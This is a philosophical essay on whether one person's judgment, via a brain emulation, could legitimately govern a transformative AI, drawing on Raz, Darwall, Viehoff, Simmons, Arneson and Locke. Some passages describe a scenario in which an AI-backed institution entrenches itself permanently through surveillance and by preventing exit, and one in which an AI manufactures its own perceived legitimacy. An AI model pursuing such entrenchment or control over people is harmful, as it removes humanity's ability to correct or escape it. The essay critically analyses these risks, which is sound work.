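# Whether One Person's Judgment Could Legitimately Govern a Transformative AI

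## The proposal, and why good values do not settle who may rule

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Whoever directs such a system could in effect govern everyone, so much of the work on AI safety concerns what, or whom, it ought to follow. One recurring proposal is to choose a single person thought to be wise and kind, and let that person's judgment settle what the AI does. Because people think slowly, tire and die, the proposal often includes a brain emulation, a working computer copy of the person's brain that would presumably think and judge as the person would.

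The proposal's appeal is partly technical. Nobody knows how to write down good values in a form that a machine would reliably follow, but a copy of a decent person would already have them. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), an advocate offers such a copy as an existence proof. A scanned copy of a human brain, run faster than the original, would be a more capable agent with nearly the same aims. Without a scanner, a program would have to learn about the person from behaviour, psychology and the physics of the brain, while acting on its best guess at the person's interests, until it worked much as a copy would. The advocate does not believe in "human values" in general and wants AI aligned to one individual at a time.

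Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, gives a reason to choose that individual with care. Emulations might multiply very fast, outpace human thought and build successors more capable than themselves. It would be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to the human population. Shulman rightly lists loyalty separately from humane sentiments, because a person can have admirable values and still have little patience with the arrangements other people have made.

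The existence proof is also limited, because it concerns only how well a copy would serve its original. It doesn't establish what sort of person the original is, or whether being that sort of person is enough to justify governing everyone else.

### How much the chosen person controls

The chosen person is the human in this role. In the most hands-off version of the proposal, engineers find out what she values and make that the AI's goal, and nobody needs to ask her anything again.

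In another version, she or her copy decides case by case. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, describes how this might work. An institution facing a new or high-stakes question could start up a copy of the emulation in its original state, brief it on the facts and act on its answer. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate the question.

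The narrowest version gives her only a veto over proposals made by the AI or other people. Some writers on AI safety call the person in this position the Last Judge.

How much power a veto gives one person depends on what happens after she refuses a plan. If the world stays as it was, she can only prevent things. If the AI keeps revising the plan until she accepts it, the final plan will be largely hers. The wider forms of control carry different risks for everyone else. A person who decides case by case may change her mind for the worse, while a goal fixed in advance may be impossible for anyone to improve later.

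### Ada

Suppose a laboratory close to building a transformative AI picks a woman called Ada and copies her brain. Her values are excellent, and she is kind, fair, well informed and patient with people who disagree with her. Suppose too that the copy is faithful and stays so, although the advocate of uploading expects a copy to drift from its original unless someone acts to prevent it. The laboratory connects the copy to the AI, lets it decide case by case, and tells nobody else until the copy is in charge.

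Some weeks later, a fisherman on a coast that Ada has never visited receives an order to leave the bay where his family has always fished. The order is right, since the fish stock is close to collapse and the copy has arranged fair compensation. Ada's values are good, but nobody has yet told the fisherman what reason he has to accept her rule.

The same problem arises in everyday life. If a colleague who drives better than you takes your car one morning, meaning to drive you wherever you need to go from now on, you would be safer, but she has still taken your car. Her driving record would be an odd answer to your complaint. Or a wise neighbour might let herself into your house, redo the family budget and set the children's bedtimes, and the household might run better for it. It might have been sensible to ask her advice, but that does not put her in charge of your household.

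Philosophers describe this difference as one between theoretical and practical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, a theoretical authority is an expert whose advice gives people reasons to believe something but leaves them free to take it or not. A practical authority gives people reasons to act, typically by placing them under duties. Ada's excellence makes her at most a theoretical authority. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, asks would-be rulers "what makes you boss?" Doctors have medical expertise, but he traces their right to perform procedures mainly to the patient's consent.

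The cases of the car and the household establish that merit alone does not give someone a right to rule, but they have limits. If you are drunk, your colleague may well take the keys for the night. Cars and households also already belong to somebody, whereas nobody yet holds the post of directing a transformative AI, so a defender of the laboratory can say that Ada has usurped no one's place. The defender still needs a further premise to connect merit to a right to rule, and may have one.

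Merit could also matter in a more modest way. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) distinguishes the claim that people must obey someone because she is an expert from the claim that experts should fill certain offices, where the duty to obey the office-holder rests on other grounds. If the nations of the world had created an office for directing the AI, Ada's excellence would be a good reason to appoint her. But if they appointed someone less able by mistake, that person would have the authority, not Ada. No such office exists in the example, so the laboratory can appeal only to her excellence, which would have to support the duty to obey directly.

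### Legitimacy, authority and perceived legitimacy

Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, describe the general problem as why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. Legitimacy here means the moral right to rule, not merely the power to do so. Authority means the power to give others a duty to obey by issuing a directive.

If Ada has authority over the fisherman in matters of fishing, her order makes it his duty to leave the bay. Viehoff points out that authority of this kind binds at least sometimes even when the directive is mistaken. The fisherman might also leave for reasons other than her say-so, and these are easy to confuse with authority. He may already have a duty not to wipe out the stock, in which case he must stop whether or not Ada tells him to. Or he may leave out of prudence, because a patrol will otherwise take his boat.

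Philosophers call such a duty content-independent because it comes from the source of the command, not the merits of what the command requires. Many also think it is pre-emptive, meaning that it replaces some of the considerations a person would otherwise weigh. Similarly, someone who has promised to help a friend move house should not weigh how pleasant it would be to go to the beach instead. Other philosophers doubt that commands ever exclude considerations, and treat a command as an especially weighty reason to be considered alongside the others.

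"Legitimate" can also mean something weaker. An army that occupies territory after a just war may be morally justified in coercing the inhabitants, who may have no duty to obey it and may even be justified in trying to escape. Estlund defines legitimacy by whether a state may permissibly issue and enforce its commands, given the process that produced them, and he treats authority as a separate matter. An argument from emergency might establish only a weaker form of legitimacy for Ada, in which her copy may coerce people but they have no duty to obey her.

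Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean only this belief. He found its main sources in tradition, faith in the rulers and trust in legality. Studying this belief is a sensible way to explain why people obey.

Weber's usage runs into trouble as an account of the right to rule, as Simmons (1999) explains in *Justification and Legitimacy*. Calling a state legitimate describes the state and its rights, but on Weber's usage it describes the feelings of the state's subjects. Worse, a state could then create its own right to rule by indoctrination or mind control. This is a practical worry if Ada's copy is in charge of an AI that might shape much of what people read and hear. Weber's usage could also deny legitimacy to an unpopular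 ruler who has every right to rule. Not everyone separates legitimacy from belief so sharply. The political theorist David Beetham holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people simply believing that it is legitimate. Even Simmons allows that attitudes may form part of the argument for a state's legitimacy, though he denies that legitimacy consists in them.

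### Merits and rights over a person

Simmons is mainly concerned with a different confusion, between justifying an institution and showing that it is legitimate. This is the confusion that matters most for Ada. Justifying an institution, as he uses the word, means answering objections to it by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than the feasible alternatives. Showing that it is legitimate with respect to you means showing that it has a right over you in particular, which includes the exclusive right to impose binding duties on you, to have you comply with them and to enforce them. In the tradition of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, that right depends on your actual dealings with the institution, above all on whether you consented.

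He draws an analogy with a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and useful, its existence may be a good thing, and it may treat its willing clients impeccably. None of that gives it "a right to have you as a client" or to send you a bill.

A natural objection is that a state's merits consist in treating its subjects well, so a state with these merits must also have the right to rule them. Simmons replies that a state can be good on balance and still treat some people badly. Even a state that benefited everybody would not obviously gain a right to direct them, because we do not ordinarily think that giving people benefits they did not request entitles someone to give them orders. The fisherman's compensation, however fair, is also an unrequested benefit.

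Immanuel Kant poses a deeper challenge. On Simmons's reading, Kant argues that people's rights can be secure only under common laws, that everyone is therefore obligated to leave the lawless condition and join a civil society, and that the state has authority because it is necessary. A defender of Ada could make nearly the same argument that the world will not be safe until somebody directs the transformative AI, so everyone must accept direction. Simmons answers that an obligation to enter some civil society does not by itself create an obligation to obey a particular one.

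Ada's good values do not settle whether she may rule. Suppose a rival laboratory has quietly prepared a copy of Bea, whose values are just as good. If Ada's values oblige the fisherman to obey her, Bea's equally oblige him to obey Bea, and the two may well disagree about the bay. A defender can reply that there must be one ruler and that Ada is already in charge. This reply has some force, since coordination requires people to settle on somebody. But it bases Ada's claim on her having been in power first rather than on her values.

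How much the distinction between justification and legitimacy matters depends on how demanding a notion of legitimacy one uses. Simmons uses a demanding one, and he acknowledges that many contemporary political philosophers, including John Rawls and Thomas Nagel, use the same arguments to justify a state and to show that it is legitimate. If legitimacy is only a moral permission to rule, with no corresponding duty to obey, it is much closer to justification. On the version of justification Simmons prefers, a justified institution still gives people moral reasons not to undermine it and, typically, to support it. So the fisherman might have good reason not to sabotage Ada's computers but no duty to obey her.

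### Reach, exit and reversal

People already live under states they never chose. Simmons grants that they may never get free of them, because states claim virtually all habitable land. But there are many states, and people can sometimes move between them. Rulers also die, and they depend on officials and soldiers who have their own aims and may refuse an order.

Forethought's study describes how advanced AI could remove these safeguards. An institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could hand every task it needs to survive to AI systems built to share its aims. It could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival institution or leaving its domain to settle uninhabited space. Digital error correction and spare copies would preserve its founding values, and an emulation in its original state could rule on new questions. Forethought estimates that such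 an institution could last for at least millions of years.

Forethought claims that this would be feasible, but does not say it is likely. Its claims depend on AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and on a way to make that AI pursue the intended goals, which Forethought says nobody yet has. The headline claim also depends on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution, and a laboratory acting in secret is far from having that agreement.

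If Ada's rule did become permanent, however, nobody could correct a bad selection later, and people born centuries later would live under a choice made by a few employees of one laboratory. But the advocate of uploading presents it as a plan to prevent human extinction, and if extinction is the alternative, a complaint about who picked Ada may seem minor by comparison.

Theorists disagree about what, beyond good values, could give her a right to rule. Consent theorists answer that only the agreement of the people she rules could do it. Others ask whether her credentials are acceptable from every reasonable standpoint, including mistaken ones. Theorists of domination object to anyone being subject to another's power to interfere at will, however kindly the holder uses it. A defender might instead claim that she has a mandate, an authorisation to decide for others, because she can represent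 them. AI developers have argued over their own version of this question. There are further disputes over whether good results can make up for a wrongful selection, whether limits and a power of recall would help, and what people's willingness to accept a ruler can prove.

Instrumentalists answer that nothing more is needed, because a right to rule depends only on how the results of that rule compare with those of the feasible alternatives. The economist Bryan Caplan expressed some of this view's appeal in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to Estlund. He wrote that "because I know best", if true, seemed to him a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

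## The view that the best judge has a right to decide

Caplan's "because I know best" is an old argument. Plato wrote the *Republic* in Athens in the fourth century BC, and Viehoff considers it perhaps the most influential statement of epistocracy, the view that those who know best should rule.

### Plato's navigator

Socrates, the main speaker, asks his companions to picture a ship. The owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is rather deaf and short-sighted and knows little about the sea. The sailors quarrel over who should steer. None of them has learned navigation, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They pester the owner for the helm, drug him or get him drunk, and help themselves to the stores. They give the name of navigator to whoever is best at persuading the owner. A real navigator has to study the seasons, sky, stars and winds, but the sailors dismiss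 such a man as a useless stargazer.

Readers usually take the owner to be the people of a democratic city and the sailors to be its politicians. Plato blames the navigator's uselessness on those who refuse to use him. He concludes that cities' troubles will not end until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy seriously. His rulers spend ten years on mathematics, five on philosophical argument and fifteen in junior posts, and reach the highest office only at fifty. They own no private property, and they would rather do philosophy than rule. Plato sees this reluctance as an advantage because he thinks the least eager rulers govern best.

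A defender of Ada can compare her to the navigator. The ship is also a better comparison than the car or the household, because everyone is aboard and will drown if the wrong person steers.

Two features of the story fit Ada less well. First, the ship belongs to someone other than the navigator. Socrates says that it is unnatural for a navigator to beg the sailors to let him rule; they should ask him, just as the sick should go to the doctor's door. The navigator must therefore wait to be asked, but Ada's laboratory did not wait. Second, navigation is knowledge of how to reach a port, whereas the passengers normally choose the port. Plato assumes that philosophers know what is good, and so know the destination too. Anyone who recommends Ada for her values must similarly claim that some people are experts about what ought to be done as well as how to do it.

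Many people would deny that such expertise exists. Viehoff warns that if no political decision is better than another, or if nobody can judge such decisions better than anybody else, it becomes hard to explain how we criticise politicians or choose between candidates.

Suppose Ada is an expert of this kind. Her expertise may deserve a reward, but it does not follow that the reward should be power. Viehoff asks why respecting experts should mean obeying them, when one could listen carefully to them or give them a trophy. A better argument for Ada's rule would be about how it benefits the people under it.

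### Power over others as a thing nobody owns

Arneson (2009), a political philosopher, begins *Democracy is not intrinsically just* with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*: "things belong to people who are good for them". In the play, a judge gives a child to the servant who looked after him rather than to the mother who left him behind. Arneson takes a similar view of political power.

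Arneson's argument depends on the difference between running your own life and running other people's. You may have a basic right to decide whom to marry, but a vote is a small share of power over everybody else, and Arneson denies that anyone has a basic right to power over others. Parents, for comparison, have power over small children because children generally do better that way, and parents can lose it if the children do badly enough. He thinks political power should likewise go wherever it best protects everyone's rights and interests. If democracy protects them best, citizens should have the vote for that reason, but they would have no separate complaint about losing it if another system protected them better.

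According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can evaluate democracy either by its outcomes, compared with those of other methods, or by qualities inherent in the method. Arneson thinks that who should rule depends only on outcomes. He does not advocate benevolent dictatorship, because he thinks that, on the evidence, democracy is the system most likely to produce just decisions, though he regards this finding as contingent and uncertain. Ada's defender also judges by outcomes but disputes that democracy is the most likely to produce just decisions in one unusual case.

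Unchecked rulers have a poor record, and a defender of Ada's rule has to explain why that record is weak evidence about her. The defender might say that nobody selected those rulers for their kindness, or that none of them could run at the speed of a computer. The defender also has to show that Ada's rule would be better than the other feasible ways of directing the AI, including some that nobody has tried. That might be easy to show if the alternative were a catastrophe, although an emergency might not justify a standing right to rule. Under Arneson's principle, Ada owns power no more than the voters do, so she should give way to Bea if Bea would do better.

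One argument against Arneson's standard is that people will never agree on which decisions are just, but they can tell a fair procedure from an unfair one, and democracy is a fair way to handle their disagreement. An instrumentalist can answer that fairness is itself a moral matter, so someone who is confident about which procedures are fair cannot claim to know nothing about justice. A coin toss would also be fair, but few people would want to decide the fisherman's case that way.

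Another argument is that because people are one another's equals, none of them should have more power than the rest. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, an online summary of Arneson's case, gives a simplified version of his reply. People may be equal in some ways, but they differ greatly in how willing they are to work out what justice demands and in the skills that political work requires. On this view, the only reasons for giving everyone a say are instrumental, such as preventing corrupt elites from abusing power. That reason doesn't apply to Ada, because we have supposed that she is not corrupt, but people would have no such assurance about a real candidate.

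The political philosopher Steven Wall also doubts that equality requires equal political power. If equality means giving everyone's interests the same weight, a single ruler could in principle do that better than a majority that neglects its minorities. If it means that nobody should look down on anybody else, much depends on how people regard those who hold power. Passengers, for example, do not usually see the pilot as a superior kind of person. On this view, unequal power may well cause some people to treat others as inferiors, but whether it does is a question of fact, and the answer could vary from one society to another.

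Marmor disagrees in *Authority Equality and Democracy*, arguing that fairness is part of what makes a practical authority legitimate and that fairness in politics requires an equal distribution of power. If he is right, good results alone could not make Ada's rule legitimate, because it would still be unfair. The comparison with the pilot is also less reassuring if Ada's authority, unlike a pilot's, covers everything and never ends. But given Wall's doubt, egalitarians still need to explain what is wrong with unequal power when it harms no one's interests and expresses no contempt.

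### Raz's service conception

Even if Arneson is right about where power should go, the fisherman may still ask why he has a duty to obey whoever holds it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the service conception of authority, because on this view an authority's job is to help the people under it do what they already have reason to do. In *The Problem of Authority*, his 2006 revision of the theory, Raz describes the problem as how one person could be justified in subjecting his will to another's.

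The central claim is the normal justification thesis. The thesis is that the normal way to establish Ada's authority over the fisherman is to show that he would probably comply better with the reasons he already has if he took her directives as binding and tried to follow them than if he tried to follow those reasons directly. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) illustrates this with a legislator who tells drivers which side of the road to use. Drivers already have good reason not to crash into each other, and they avoid crashes much more successfully by treating the directive as binding than by each choosing a side for themselves.

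According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects. If Ada closes the bay, she should do so because of the fisherman's own reasons, not because the laboratory wants to impress its investors. His reasons need not be selfish. They include his future catch, his neighbours' livelihoods and his duty not to wipe out the stock.

The pre-emption thesis is that an authority's directives, like promises, replace some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh in deciding what to do. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) gives the example of a speed limit. A driver who treats the limit as binding stops estimating how fast she can safely drive, and over many journeys she will probably drive more safely as a result.

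In 2006 Raz paired the normal justification thesis with what he calls the independence condition, which limits authority to matters on which it is better to act correctly than to decide for oneself without an authority's help. Viehoff mentions romantic choices as a case where acting on your own judgment can matter more than getting the answer right. A wise matchmaker might find the fisherman a better wife than he would find for himself, but the fisherman would still have no duty to marry her.

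As McBride notes, Raz does not think that satisfying the normal justification thesis is always necessary or always sufficient for authority. Raz also holds that a political authority can rarely be legitimate unless it is effective, because much of its value lies in getting many people to act together. That gives Ada some advantage over Bea if Ada's copy is the one running the AI. But power is not enough to give someone authority, even when using it is justified. Raz points out that he might be justified in knocking out and locking up people with a dangerous disease to protect the public, without having authority over them.

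### Authority by person and by subject

Suppose that in matters of public health the fisherman does what his reasons require 60% of the time when he relies on his own judgment, but would do so 80% of the time if he followed Ada's directives. Because he would do better by following her, the normal justification thesis counts in favour of her authority over him in public health.

The same numbers show why Raz wants directives to replace the fisherman's own reasoning. Suppose every decision has one right and one wrong option, and the fisherman's mistakes are unrelated to Ada's. In a hundred decisions, they will disagree about 44 times, and Ada will be right in 32 of those. If he always follows her, he gets 80 decisions right. If he overrides her in a random half of their disagreements, he gets only 70, and if he overrides her every time, he gets 60. He gains from overriding her only if he can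 pick out her mistakes. Raz observes that we can sometimes spot a mistake without redoing the reasoning. For example, if exactly one number in a long addition is a decimal fraction, a whole-number sum must be wrong. Raz leaves open whether such clear mistakes cancel a directive's force.

Suppose the fisherman could also be right or wrong in choosing a religion, again with a 60% chance of being right alone and 80% with Ada. The independence condition would deny Ada authority over this choice. Part of the value of a religious life is that it is one's own response to the question, and a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy does not justify handing the question over. The table adds an epidemiologist who lives in the same town and two more subjects on which the fisherman must decide.

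| Person and subject | Right alone | Right following Ada | Do the figures support Ada's authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherman, public health | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| Epidemiologist, public health | 85% | 80% | No, because obeying makes her less accurate |
| Fisherman, how much to catch | 50% | 85% | Yes |
| Fisherman, when the bay is safe to sail | 90% | 75% | No, because he knows the bay better |
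| Fisherman, religion | 60% | 80% | No, because this is his to decide |

So Ada has authority over some people on some subjects, and she may gain or lose it as they learn. Raz accepts this result for ordinary governments. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he suggests that a government may lack authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety, or over someone who has lived beside a river all their life on how to navigate that river.

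Piecemeal authority over matters such as a fisherman's catch and his vaccinations is much narrower than the authority Ada's copy would claim. Viehoff draws on the political philosopher Leslie Green, who observes that states claim the ability to regulate the vital interests of everyone in their territory. A transformative AI that took its orders from one person might claim at least as much.

Coordination can fill some of the gaps. A quarantine works only if nearly everyone observes the same one, so the epidemiologist might do best to follow Ada's rules even where she would have written better ones. Her figure for following Ada would then rise above her figure for acting alone. But this argument supports whoever most people already follow. It would support Bea equally if she were in charge, because it requires only that the rules be tolerable, not that the person making them be unusually good.

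The percentages also don't show how bad the mistakes are. Viehoff notes that an expert's reliability depends partly on how far off she is when she is wrong. If Ada's errors in the remaining 20% were disastrous and the fisherman's errors in his 40% were small, he might do better without her. Having millions of people obey the same judge adds a further danger, because they all make her mistakes at once, while people who decide separately make different ones.

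### A reason to follow is not a right to command

Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, thinks that someone can satisfy Raz's normal justification thesis without having authority. In his example, he has prudential reasons to save for retirement and would act on them best by simply following a financial expert's directives. Following them would be sensible, but that would not give the expert the standing to order him to save, and he would not owe her obedience.

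The example rests on Darwall's view that all practical authority includes the standing to hold another person accountable. If someone has his foot on yours, for instance, you can demand that he move it, and he is answerable to you if he refuses. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall agrees with Raz that genuine authority creates pre-emptive reasons, but he traces them to accountability. The benefits of treating someone as an authority are, in his phrase, "reasons of the wrong kind" for thinking that she is one. Similarly, showing that society would be happier if it recognised certain rights would not show that we have them. In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007), Himma also denies that the normal justification thesis can ground legitimate authority. Estlund calls the bare step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy", and Jason Brennan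 replies that the case for rule by the competent need not take that step.

Raz agrees that the financial expert has no practical authority but denies that she satisfies his normal justification thesis. Once she has told Darwall which pension fund is best and he believes her, he knows as much about that choice as she does, and he no longer does better by treating her words as a command. McBride infers from this reply that the thesis does not hold for any instruction that leaves the two people equally knowledgeable about the matter. Authority remains where the instruction does more than pass on an expert's opinion. Raz's examples are coordinating people and fixing boundaries that reason leaves vague, such as the exact length of a fishing season.

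The reply saves the theory but weakens the case for Ada, which rested largely on her superior judgment. If her directive about the bay merely reports that the fish stock is near collapse, the fisherman can believe her and act on his own reasons, so she is only an adviser again. She is left to command only in the part of the job that depends least on wisdom.

Star and Delmas defend Raz more boldly. They imagine a man who hires a life coach to improve his self-discipline, and they see nothing odd in saying that her order to get up at seven binds him. We could criticise him as imprudent for staying in bed, even if we would not blame him morally. They suspect that people share Darwall's intuition because we rarely know what is best for another adult. They think the intuition will fade if we imagine a teacher who knows what is best for her student, and a student who has good grounds for believing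 that she knows. They even consider whether an alarm clock could have authority over the person it wakes. To anyone who thinks that authority is a relation between people, this example will seem to refute Raz's view.

Star and Delmas also discuss a case very close to Ada's. A stranger has secretly gathered extremely accurate information about you and arrives with an instruction that could change your life. They compare him with a coach you hired to do the same thing. Darwall's sympathisers can say that the coach has authority because you agreed to it, while the stranger has none. Star and Delmas reply that Raz can also explain the difference, because you have well-grounded trust in the coach but not in the stranger. Neither explanation helps the laboratory, because the fisherman made no agreement with Ada and had never heard of her until her copy took charge.

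### Finding the expert

Viehoff bases an argument on this problem of trust that doesn't rely on Darwall's account of authority or on any claim that people are equals. He accepts for the sake of argument that there are moral experts and that obeying one could in principle be a duty. Such a duty would exist to compensate for the subject's unreliable judgment, so obeying must not require him to rely on judgment that is just as unreliable. If the fisherman is no better at identifying the expert and her directives than he is at judging fisheries policy for himself, he gains nothing by obeying her. Viehoff remarks that even a society of slaveholders would have to accept this point if it based the masters' authority on their superior knowledge.

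In the public health example, the fisherman is right 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time when he follows Ada. If several people claim to be the best judge and everyone but Ada is always wrong, he must pick her out more than 75% of the time to improve on his own record, because 80% of 75% is 60%. He must therefore be more reliable at identifying her than he is at judging public health. If the others are right 40% of the time, he needs to pick her out only slightly more than half the time. Viehoff says that the subject must be better at identifying the expert than at judging the original question, usually by a good margin. The arithmetic shows that this requirement is too strict when the false claimants are mediocre but about right when they are dangerous, and control of a transformative AI would attract dangerous ones.

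The best moral judge is harder to identify than a good shoemaker or doctor. We can tell whether shoes fit without knowing how to make them, and we can count how many of a doctor's patients recover, but we have only our own moral judgment with which to assess someone else's. A fisherman who thinks his family's claim to the bay outweighs the interests of people not yet born will count Ada's decision against her, while his neighbour who thinks the reverse will count it in her favour.

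Viehoff allows one way round this difficulty. If you often disagree with someone at first but come to share her view after more reflection, you have some evidence that she judges better than you do when time is short. People could test Ada this way for years, but they would not all reach the same answer, because their considered judgments also differ and a large society has many candidates. One person might end up with good reason to follow Ada and another to follow Bea, whereas political authority requires most people to have reason to obey the same person.

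Judging candidates by how they reason, instead of what they conclude, helps only a little. We can fairly easily tell that someone is generally unbiased and reflective, but many people are. Recognizing the qualities that would distinguish the best moral judge, such as a fine sense of which considerations matter, takes moral judgment, so people who disagree about moral questions will also disagree about who has those qualities.

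A society could instead follow the expert for some reason other than expertise. Small children obey their parents because they are their parents, and they benefit from the parents' better judgment without knowing that this justifies the arrangement. Similarly, everyone might adopt the rule "obey whoever the AI obeys". If the AI obeyed Ada, they would all benefit from her judgment and follow the same ruler.

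Viehoff doubts that such a rule would stay beneficial in politics. Positions of authority bring rewards, so people without expertise have a reason to acquire whatever feature the rule picks out. Subjects who don't know why they are obeying can't tell when to stop. State institutions can step in when parents go badly wrong, but normally no outside party can do the same for a whole political order. Ada's case changes the balance of these worries slightly. Ambitious rivals have fewer openings if her copy never gives up its place, but if the copy gradually becomes unlike the woman the laboratory scanned, the rule will still require everyone to obey it.

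Ada's defender has a fair reply on questions that depend mostly on facts. People with different moral views can agree that a doctor cures more patients, and they could agree that Ada's vaccination campaigns save more lives. Viehoff discusses a similar case, in which a passenger has a heart attack on a plane and a doctor tells you how to resuscitate him. You should do what the doctor says because he says it. But his authority depends on your already having good reason to save the passenger, and he needs no special insight into whether you do. Governments, by contrast, claim to give final answers about what people must do once everything has been weighed. Ada could earn the doctor's kind of authority over large parts of medicine and engineering without earning the government's kind.

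Viehoff also acknowledges that his conclusion depends on facts about pluralistic societies and how people form moral beliefs. The conclusion would be weaker if people's moral views grew much closer together, but widespread disagreement is a safe assumption for now.

### Goodness that people cannot check

In the example, Ada's values are assumed to be excellent, but the fisherman, unlike the reader, cannot take that as given. This matters for Raz because he adds a condition about knowledge. *The Limits of Knowability* would be a fair name for the problem with that condition.

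The phrase comes from the title of *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, an essay critical of the condition. The condition is that subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. McBride divides it into two parts. Ada must know better than the fisherman what he should do, and he must be able to know that she does. Assuming that Ada is good helps with only the first part.

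Star and Delmas, who side with Raz, admit that the condition is hard to state. If it is too weak, people whom the subject has no real grounds to trust will have authority over her. If it is too strict, she will know enough to act on the expert's opinion as advice, and the expert will no longer have practical authority over her.

The condition concerns what people are able to find out. Viehoff says that an expert's authority stands if a subject could reliably identify her and simply fails to do so. A fisherman could not escape a duty by refusing to look at a long public record of Ada's decisions. But the laboratory in the example gave him no record to look at, so its secrecy weakens her claim even on a theory on which authority depends only on how well people act on their reasons. Publishing her decisions for some years beforehand would have helped, at least on questions where people can recognise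 success.

Arneson's standard is easier to meet. It gives power to whoever would do the most good with it, and a ruler can do good to people who have no idea how good she is. If the stipulation is true, this standard could permit Ada to hold power without giving the fisherman a duty to obey her. But the people in the laboratory would have to apply the standard, and they can't rely on the stipulation either. They have to assess Ada using their own moral judgment, and they may be wrong about her.

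Viehoff thinks that people who choose someone for an office may rely on their judgment of a candidate even when those she will govern cannot check it, provided that the office has authority on other grounds. He advises them to discount their judgment for the chance that they are poor judges of reliability, and to discount it more heavily the longer the choice will last. Voters choosing someone for four years can concentrate on the problems they see now, but the designers of a constitution have to allow for later problems that call for different virtues. A laboratory that copies Ada once and never reconsiders is in the designers' position, except that its choice could last far longer.

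## The view that no one may rule without consent

A consent theorist holds that only the fisherman can give Ada a right to direct him, however good she is, because it would be a right over him.

The classic source is Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke holds that people are naturally free to act and to use their possessions as they think fit, without anyone's permission, within the limits of a moral law that binds everyone even without a government. They are also naturally equal, in the sense that nobody has more power or jurisdiction than anybody else. Any right one adult has to command another must therefore be acquired, and Locke concludes that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another, without his own consent".

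For Locke, consent has two stages. Each person first agrees to form a community with others, and a majority of that community may then decide for the rest. Anyone who stays out keeps the freedom he had before, which is why Locke thinks the others may unite without asking him. If every other household on the coast swore obedience to Ada, the oath would bind them but not the fisherman. A worldwide vote wouldn't bind him either, because there is no worldwide community he could have joined whose majority could settle such things.

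Ada's copy may think faster than any human being, so it matters that Locke's equality concerns power and not talent. The Scottish philosopher David Hume did appeal to talent, arguing that people are so nearly equal in strength, and even in mental powers until education improves them, that only their own consent could at first have put them under anyone's authority. A large enough gap in ability would undo that argument. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, thinks the argument proves little even without such a gap, since natural equality rules out only authority based on natural superiority, and authority might still have some basis other than consent.

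Estlund also doubts that natural freedom supports Locke's conclusion. If "naturally free" means that no adult is under another's authority without accepting it, the premise repeats the conclusion. If it means that authority always needs a moral justification, the premise is true but leaves open what the justification could be. The objection is fair, although many people find Locke's premise more obvious than any argument for it. Nearly everyone agrees that valid consent can create authority, but they disagree about whether anything else can.

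### Asking eight billion people

The laboratory could have asked people, but their agreement would have counted only if, among other conditions, they understood what they were agreeing to. Estlund gives the example of lending someone your car. Your consent still counts if the borrower changes the radio station, but arguably not if, unknown to you, he has no driving licence. Similarly, the fisherman needn't know how a brain scanner works, but he would need to know which subjects the copy will decide, whether it might change, and whether anyone could remove it.

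His agreement would also have to be voluntary. If the copy already controls the port and the electricity supply when it asks him, he may agree only because refusing seems risky. He must also have a real option to refuse, because if he says no and Ada governs him anyway, the laboratory has only asked for his opinion.

Unanimity is a very demanding standard. If 99% of eight billion people agreed, 80 million would not have agreed, and even one refusal in a million would leave 8,000 people outside Ada's authority. Children cannot give valid consent, so somebody would have to ask them when they grew up, and then ask everyone born later. A transformative AI might make asking everyone feasible for the first time, because it could talk to them all at once in their own languages, but then the party seeking power would be explaining the terms.

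Ada needs everyone's agreement only if she is to rule everyone. She could govern those who agreed and leave the others alone unless they threatened somebody. Estlund notes that, for Locke, people may punish wrongs themselves where there is no public system of justice. A consent theorist can therefore let Ada stop a man from building a terrible weapon without holding that he must obey her. The fisherman is a harder case because fish swim between the waters of people who have agreed and people who haven't. If his overfishing wrongs his neighbours, perhaps Ada may protect them, but so may anyone else, and this gives her no right to govern him in other matters, such as taxes.

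Even unanimous consent might not be enough. Estlund observes that most major consent theorists treated some rights as inalienable, so that a person could not become a slave even by sincerely agreeing to it. Complete and permanent authority over someone is uncomfortably close to slavery, however kind Ada is. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) accepts that a contract for a house can bind you even if you later change your mind, but he sees no reason to hold middle-aged citizens to a political justification they accepted in college. He is discussing when a state may coerce people, not when they have a duty to obey, and he concludes that even universal acceptance does not justify coercion if people could reasonably come to reject the justification later.

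The laboratory asked nobody for consent except perhaps Ada, and her agreement to being copied could not count as the fisherman's consent. The laboratory might hope that people will consent afterwards. Locke accepts that later consent can legitimize even a usurper, provided that people are free to refuse.

### The sleeper on the ship

Perhaps the fisherman has consented without saying so. Locke thought that people who use a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly agree to obey it while they are there.

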